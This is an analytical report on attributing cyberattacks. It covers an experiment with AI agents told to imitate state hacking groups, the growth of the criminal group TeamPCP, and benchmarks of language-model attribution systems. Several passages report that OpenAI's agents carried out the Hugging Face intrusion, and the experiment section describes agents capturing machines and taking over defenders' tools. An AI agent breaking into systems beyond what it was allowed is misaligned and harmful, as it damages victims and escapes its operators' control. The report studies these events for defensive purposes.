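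Balassone and colleagues measured how many machines the attackers captured, how soon the defender noticed them, and how closely their techniques matched the assigned group's profile. They count all ten attacks on the company network as successful and all ten on the other network as failures or draws. The split is slightly less clear than that, because two experiments each ended with two captured machines, but one was scored as a win for the attacker and the other as a win for the defender.

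In the company network, where the attackers got furthest, the matches were as follows.

| Group imitated | Country | Techniques observed | Found in the group's profile | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT29 | Russia | 41 | 33 | 80% |
| APT28 | Russia | 45 | 32 | 71% |
| APT41 | China | 42 | 27 | 64% |
| APT44 | Russia | 42 | 25 | 60% |
| Lazarus Group | North Korea | 38 | 21 | 55% |

The last column is what researchers call precision. A second measure, recall, uses the same matches but divides them by the size of the profile:

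precision = matching techniques ÷ techniques the agent used

recall = matching techniques ÷ techniques in the group's profile

Across all experiments, agents used only 4 to 34% of the techniques in their group's profile that were possible on these networks. An agent can therefore have high precision while doing little that is typical of the group. For example, every attacker began by scanning the network and guessing passwords, and all five profiles include those techniques, so matching them raises the score for APT28 without making APT28 any more likely than Lazarus.

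A score shows successful imitation only if it is clearly higher for the assigned group than for the other four. The scores of 55 to 80% compare each agent only with the group it was told to imitate. In all 20 experiments, the attacker was also told to imitate a group, so the results don't show how well an agent without that instruction would have matched the same profiles.

#### Impersonation or loss of fingerprints

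The paper argues that agents imitate a group so well that analysts could mistake them for it, but also that the agents' behaviour is "too generic" to distinguish one assigned group from another. These arguments are in tension, since an analyst may accuse the wrong country if the first is right, but a careful analyst would make no accusation if the second is.

The results favour the second argument. Agents imitating different groups began in the same way and differed only later, in the attacks that got far enough. In 8 of the 10 attacks on the company network, the agents took over Velociraptor, a program that defenders use to manage and inspect computers, although no group's profile included this.

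Even this similarity may be largely due to the laboratory setup. The networks contained ready-made passwords for the defenders' tools, so different attackers had good reason to take the same route. All the attackers also used the same model and software. Balassone and colleagues acknowledge that other models might behave differently. If they do, analysts could learn to recognise particular models by their behaviour, but this would identify only the tool, as a scanner's fingerprint does.

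None of the agents used custom malware, encrypted command channels or techniques for destroying evidence, although several of the real groups are known for such methods. Their absence could reveal an imitation. The Axios attribution relied on the detailed resemblance between two unpublished backdoors, and an agent using standard hacking tools wouldn't have produced that resemblance.

Seven of the study's eleven authors work for Alias Robotics, which made both the attack software and the smaller defender model. Another works for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the networks. The paper declares no competing interests, but a finding that AI agents can act like state hackers, and that a small defensive model performs about as well as a leading one, could help sell these products. This commercial interest doesn't make the measurements wrong, but the way the team produced them is a further reason for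 caution. The team used the same AI model to analyse the logs and label the techniques before a person checked its work. If the model's input identified the group each agent was imitating, the model may have been more likely to report a match.

#### The evidence that remains

"Collapse" is too strong, partly because attribution by TTPs alone was weak before AI agents arrived, as *From IOCs to Group Profiles* had shown. Analysts also use evidence that the simulated networks couldn't reproduce, such as payments, domain registrations, the history of private malware and months of earlier activity.

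Stolen credentials, a storage account and a server name revealed the source of the Hugging Face intrusion. An agent imitating a group, like any other imitator, would lack that kind of access. Attackers who run agents on a commercial model also leave payment details and instructions with the provider, but they can avoid this by running an open model themselves.

Agents can also leave evidence that human intruders don't. According to HiddenLayer, Hugging Face reconstructed the attack partly from agent logs on an outside server that the intruders had used. If investigators recovered similar logs from an agent posing as APT28, they might find the instruction to impersonate the group.

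The study supports high confidence that agents built on the same model and tools can look alike in the early stages of an attack, at least under these laboratory conditions. It supports only low confidence that such agents could make experienced analysts blame a particular group. A direct test would give analysts unlabeled records of real intrusions, imitations and attacks by agents with no assigned group, and ask them who was responsible and how sure they were. The analysts should also be able to say they couldn't tell.

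## Criteria for an organised group, and how groups mature

OpenAI's agents met more of the six criteria than the marketplace silver.inc did, although no group of people was behind the agents. The table compares the main cases, and its last column rates only the claim that several people working together over time were responsible.

| Case | Criteria met | Missing or doubtful | Strongest evidence | Main rival explanation | Confidence in an organised group |
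|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call-back campaign | None clearly | All six | One client fingerprint on 99% of the attacks | Many people ran the same public test | Low |
| Model-mapping campaign | Shared control | The other five | Two addresses with matching prompts and dates | One person with a script | Low |
| Silver.inc | Continuity, route to profit | The other four | A working shop that took payments | One trader reselling other people's access | Low |
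| Ray botnet, 2025 | Continuity, shared control | The other four | Operators rebuilt it after each removal | One operator | Low alone, moderate through its link to TeamPCP |
| TeamPCP, from March 2026 | All six | Target selection, in part | Stolen credentials that opened the next target, and members' messages | Loose peers acting separately | High |
| Miasma | Shared control, coordination | The other four | The same public keys in two waves | One person, or TeamPCP members under a new name | Low |
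| Axios and Mastra | Continuity, shared control, target selection, route to profit | Coordination, division of work | A backdoor and servers that Microsoft links to earlier campaigns | A copycat, or another North Korean group | Moderate on public evidence |
| Hugging Face agents | Shared control, coordination, division of work, target selection | Continuity, route to profit | Matching records at OpenAI and Hugging Face | A professional gang | None, because OpenAI's agents did it |

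### Which criteria separate the cases

Shared control and coordination are the criteria that best separate the cases, provided analysts discount what software could have done alone. A worm carries credentials from one victim to the next without anyone choosing the victims, so the worm Miasma meets the coordination criterion even if one person released it and then did nothing. The step from Trivy to LiteLLM is better evidence of coordination, because someone had to pick LiteLLM, register a matching domain and publish with the stolen token.

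Division of work is a strong sign of organisation, but analysts can rarely see it. For both TeamPCP and the Hugging Face agents, the best evidence came from the participants' own messages. Without such records, an analyst should mark this criterion as unknown instead of unmet.

Automation, scale and technical skill are now poor signs of organisation. One script could have sent every query in the model-mapping campaign or republished all of Mastra's packages. The AI agents that Balassone and colleagues tested had no team behind them when they broke into a simulated company. A real group's apparent skill may also come partly from its tools. According to Pluto Security, Box turtle, of TeamPCP's partner xploitrs, said that TeamPCP used the AI assistants Claude and Copilot "internally for everything".

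Poor technical work doesn't rule out an organised group. The ransomware group Vect had a brand, partners and an affiliate programme, but its malware destroyed the files that victims were supposed to pay to recover.

### How TeamPCP changed

Lumelsky and Elbaz describe TeamPCP as evolving from opportunistic exploitation to large-scale supply-chain attacks. This fairly describes how the group got into systems. Its income, structure, public identity and concealment also changed, but on different dates.

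| Change | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Exposed Ray clusters by September 2025, then Docker and web servers in December | Trusted software from March 2026 |
| Income | Mining, and offers to sell access, in 2025 | Partnerships for ransomware and extortion in March 2026, and an offer to buy access in May |
| Structure | An unknown number of operators | Three partner groups by spring 2026, then contestants recruited from a forum |
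| Public identity | Probably the IronErn440 accounts | A Telegram channel in November 2025, then public claims and a contest |
| Concealment | Miners disguised as system processes | Encrypted stolen data and a command channel on a blockchain |

The change in access may have come more from recruitment than from practice. The group's leader says an unnamed partner taught it to exploit GitHub projects. If that is true, TeamPCP gained its most valuable skill from that partner. The group did plan ahead, however. Lumelsky and Elbaz found web certificates for servers used in the March attacks dated 17 March, two days before the Trivy compromise, and 22 March, one day before the attack on KICS.

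The group did not simply switch from mining to selling access. The alleged leader says he began offering access for sale in about July 2025, the same month a hijacked Ray cluster contacted masscan.cloud. The group may also have tried phishing. Between 31 October 2025 and 2 January 2026, masscan.cloud gained subdomains such as "pay", "checkout" and "bank-phish", which Lumelsky and Elbaz interpret as infrastructure for stealing payments and passwords. The certificates show that someone set up these names, but not that the pages deceived anyone, and "test-phish" suggests that some were only trials.

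TeamPCP's concealment improved unevenly. Its leader said he had come to see Mullvad VPN addresses and TruffleHog as giveaways, and the group's later worm did not use TruffleHog. But when the group served malware from a second address, it kept the unusual port 666 and the same directory layout, so analysts could connect the two servers. It also kept using masscan.cloud, the domain on its public GitHub profile.

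TeamPCP's malware shuts down on machines with Russian settings, which may have accidentally misled analysts into suspecting a Russian author. The group's leader told Inside Darknet that the shutdown was meant to avoid trouble with police in Russia and neighbouring countries, and that it took only "a few lines of code".

### Other routes to the same attacks

The Axios attackers, whose group Google traces back to 2018, also reached trusted software, but by a different route. The two attacks of 2026 suggest that the group has changed how it gets into victims' systems but still aims to steal cryptocurrency. The attackers did not open a public channel or hold a contest. A group that a state already supports has little use for a public identity, which mainly helps criminals who need customers and recruits.

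Silver.inc had customers before anyone had shown where its access came from. Miasma's operators attacked trusted software from the start, because TeamPCP had published the tools. Pluto Security counts 471 malicious files across npm and PyPI by 8 June, a week after Miasma's first attack. The operators also added their own techniques, including one that could remove a GitHub project's approval rules, publish a package and then restore the rules. A newcomer with published code can therefore look like an experienced group within days, which makes the sophistication of a first attack weak evidence of how long the attackers have worked together.

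Growth also gave TeamPCP new problems. Working with new partners led to the dispute with ShinyHunters and the leak of the private chat, and recruitment let in Google's analyst. Box turtle complained of "lack of organization and inclusion of idiots". By May the group had more people and reach than in December, but less control over both. It was giving away its worm while trying to buy whatever access strangers obtained with it.

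### TeamTNT, the group that TeamPCP admired

TeamTNT hijacked cloud servers to mine cryptocurrency, mainly in 2020 and 2021. TeamPCP's leader said that some of his group had learned from TeamTNT's campaigns and that TeamPCP's name was partly a tribute to TeamTNT. A CloudSEK timeline shows a similar start for TeamPCP.

| Date | Change in TeamTNT's attacks |
|---|---|
| February 2020 | Mining on exposed Redis servers |
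| May 2020 | Expansion to Docker |
| August 2020 | Theft of Amazon cloud credentials, and software to hide the malware |
| January 2021 | A move from Redis to Kubernetes |
| June 2021 | Theft of credentials for more than a dozen services and programs |
| July 2021 | A campaign called Chimaera, with public statistics on the group's website |

TeamTNT also cultivated an audience. Trend Micro's *Tracking the Activities of TeamTNT* reports that the group announced a Christmas campaign on Twitter and complained there about security researchers. The group claimed in another post to manage 12 programmers. CloudSEK takes this as a sign of the group's size, but nobody outside the group seems to have confirmed the number.

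TeamTNT and TeamPCP both moved from open servers to stolen credentials, and both built a public brand. CloudSEK's timeline of TeamTNT includes no poisoned software packages, ransomware partners or sales of access, so TeamTNT seems to have covered only the first part of TeamPCP's path. The resemblance is also weak evidence of a general pattern, because TeamPCP's members had studied TeamTNT. To show that criminals naturally develop this way, analysts would need to find the same pattern in groups that didn't know about each other.

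Sources disagree about when TeamTNT began, as they do about TeamPCP. CloudSEK's account starts in February 2020, while MITRE ATT&CK's *TeamTNT* (2021) dates the group to October 2019 or earlier. Trend Micro's *TeamTNT Campaigns Emphasize Importance of Addressing Cloud Security Gaps* reports a belief that the group had been active since 2011 but attracted little notice until 2020.

It is also unclear whether TeamTNT has ended. The group announced in November 2021 that it was quitting, but the security company Aqua told eSecurity Planet that the group's worms kept infecting new machines. Aqua then saw three attacks that closely resembled TeamTNT's, and eSecurity Planet reported that the group had returned. Trend Micro's *TeamTNT Returns — Or Does It?* examined a similar campaign. The scripts contained TeamTNT's banner and gave programs names such as "tntcurl", but one of the domains and parts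 of the web addresses pointed to its rival WatchDog. Trend Micro thought WatchDog or another imitator was more likely to be responsible, though it didn't rule out TeamTNT's return.

### The groups nobody traces back

Analysts usually investigate a group's early history after it has done something important, which makes the path from small crimes to large ones look more common than it is. Suppose 1,000 crews begin by hijacking exposed servers and ten of them later carry out supply-chain attacks. An analyst who traces only those ten will find that all of them started this way. But hijacking exposed servers isn't a useful warning of a supply-chain attack, because 99% of the crews that did it never carried one out.

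Public catalogues have the same bias. *From IOCs to Group Profiles* found that 73% of the 152 groups in MITRE ATT&CK had used software recorded for no other group, compared with 24% of the 800 groups in Malpedia. The study attributes this to researchers writing mostly about notorious groups, which leaves too few reports on the others to build a profile. A miner who gave up after three months may have used distinctive tools that nobody described.

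A fairer test of maturation would follow every group found hijacking servers in a given year, including those that later disappeared. Even then, some groups that seemed to disappear would only have changed their names.

### Four kinds of error

The mistakes in these cases fall into four types, each with its own remedy.

| Error | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Merging separate actors | Reports credited TeamPCP with the Shai-Hulud worm of 2025 | Require a link that a reader of published code couldn't copy |
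| Splitting one actor | IronErn440 and TeamPCP probably had the same operators, but catalogues listed them separately | Compare each new cluster with old indicators, including other companies' |
| Blaming the thief for the buyer's intrusion | Early coverage blamed TeamPCP for the whole European Commission breach | Attribute the theft, first use, copying and extortion separately |
| Trusting a claim | Reports repeated the group's own count of stolen GitHub repositories | Find a record that the speaker doesn't control, and ask what the speaker gains |

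The first two remedies conflict, because demanding very strong evidence before merging groups will leave some real groups split, and searching eagerly for old connections will produce some false ones. Lumelsky and Elbaz probably corrected a split when they connected TeamPCP to the Ray botnet. In the same article they connected both to TA-NATALSTATUS, but the evidence of common operators there is much weaker. If analysts record a separate confidence level for each link, they can later remove one without losing the other.

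Pluto Security was right to separate TeamPCP's theft of credentials from the later copying of the Commission's data. But it named ShinyHunters as the likely intruder largely because TeamPCP's leader said so, and his word is weak evidence. In the interview of 9 May, he said both that his time had "come soon to stop operating" and that the group would not stop any time soon. Three days later the group released the worm.

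### Can software attribute attacks?

Researchers have tried to automate attribution by giving language models the evidence from an attack and asking who was responsible. Rani and Shukla (2025), in *AURA*, tested a system that first searches 2,199 threat reports for similar cases. The test cases were 30 other reports, chosen to postdate the models' training data and each reduced to a list of techniques, malware, addresses and dates. The best model, GPT-4o, identified the right group in 63% of cases, included it among two guesses in 73%, and identified the right country in 87%.

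These scores flatter the system, because Rani and Shukla ran each case three times and counted it as correct if any run was right. An analyst with three different answers wouldn't know which to believe. If every case were equally hard and the runs were independent, the chance p that a single run is right would follow from:

1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.63, so p ≈ 0.28

In practice some cases are easier than others, so the figure for a single run is between 28% and 63%. With only 30 cases, chance alone could also move the reported 63% by about 16 points either way.

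The mistakes that Rani and Shukla describe are reasonable, because the system confused groups from the same country. It answered APT29 where the report had APT28 (both Russian), and Kimsuky where the report had Lazarus Group (both North Korean). That explains why it did better with countries than with groups.

*Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared general models with security-trained ones, using four existing test collections and real threat databases. GPT-5 scored 89% at linking evidence to a known actor but 71% at attributing campaigns. Its F1 score for detecting false flags, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.68 out of 1. Models often treated a widely available tool as one group's signature, or gave unstable answers when sources disagreed. Human analysts made similar mistakes in the TeamPCP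 case.

Tests of newer models haven't settled the matter. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) ran ten models on two attribution tests, CTI-Bench and AthenaBench. The tests have 50 and 100 questions respectively, according to *MiST* (2026), a study of training models for cybersecurity.

| Model | CTI-Bench, exact group only | CTI-Bench, related groups also count | AthenaBench |
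|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86% | 94% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 86% | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 | 44% | 70% | 0% |

Berriche and colleagues attribute the disagreement between the two tests largely to their scoring rules. Counting related groups as correct does add 26 points to Llama's result. But when the researchers scored both tests with the same strict method, GPT-5.4 still got 70% on one and 30% on the other, and a vendor could truthfully advertise either score. Most of the gap between that model's scores must come from the questions.

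### When the culprit isn't on the list

Most automated attribution systems choose from a fixed list of groups, so they must give a wrong answer when the attacker is not on the list. Williams, Sobey and Karafili (2026), in *High-Precision APT Malware Attribution with Out-of-Scope Resilience*, built a system that avoids this constraint. It has two yes-or-no classifiers for each known group and applies them in order of reliability. It attributes a malware sample to the group whose classifier accepts it first, and leaves it unattributed if none does.

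In the hardest test, 87% of the samples came from 60 groups missing from the training data. The system declined to name a culprit for 94% of these. Williams and colleagues also report that 92% of its attributions were right, but only for samples from groups it knew. For every 1,000 samples in this test:

870 from unknown groups × 6% ≈ 52 wrong attributions

130 from known groups = at most 130 right attributions

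130 ÷ (130 + 52) ≈ 71%

Even if the system had recognised every sample from a known group, about three in ten of its attributions would have been wrong. That error rate is still far lower than that of a system that must attribute every sample.

Grouping attacks into campaigns is harder because there are so many possible pairs. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (2026) tests a grouping method on 2,000 artificially generated attacks on AI agents. These make 1,999,000 pairs, of which 1,728 belonged together. The paper reports that its method ranked a true pair above a false one about 82% of the time, but only 2 of its 20 highest-ranked pairs were correct. True pairs were so rare that a small share of high-scoring false ones outnumbered them at the top of the list. An analyst could use such a ranking to decide which pairs to examine first, but not to declare a campaign.

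### Published labels are not the truth

All the tests on real attacks compare the software's answer with a published attribution, which may itself be wrong. *APT-ClaritySet* (2025), a large collection of malware labelled by group, estimates that 96% of its labels are accurate. Its experts checked only whether the original report named that group and described the same file, so a label copied correctly from a mistaken report would count as accurate.

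Suppose that 90% of the labels in a test are right and a system agrees with 90% of them. Its true accuracy could be 100%, if it disagreed only with the wrong labels, or 80%, if it repeated every wrong label and made its mistakes on the others. The second result is more likely for a system trained on the same companies' reports.

AURA's test is also weak because Rani and Shukla took both the evidence and the correct answer from the same report. A company that has decided that a group is responsible tends to describe the evidence that supports its conclusion, so AURA receives evidence that the company has already selected to make its case. In a real investigation, the analyst would have to find the relevant evidence among thousands of log entries.

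A system trained on news reports from 2026 might wrongly learn that TeamPCP wrote the original Shai-Hulud worm. If the test labels came from the same reports, the system would score higher by repeating this mistake than by answering "unknown".

A better test would use cases that independent records later resolved, such as the Hugging Face intrusion. Researchers could give a system only what Hugging Face knew on 16 July 2026 and ask who was responsible. No list of known hacking groups would have included OpenAI's agents, so the best answer would have been that the evidence didn't identify anyone.
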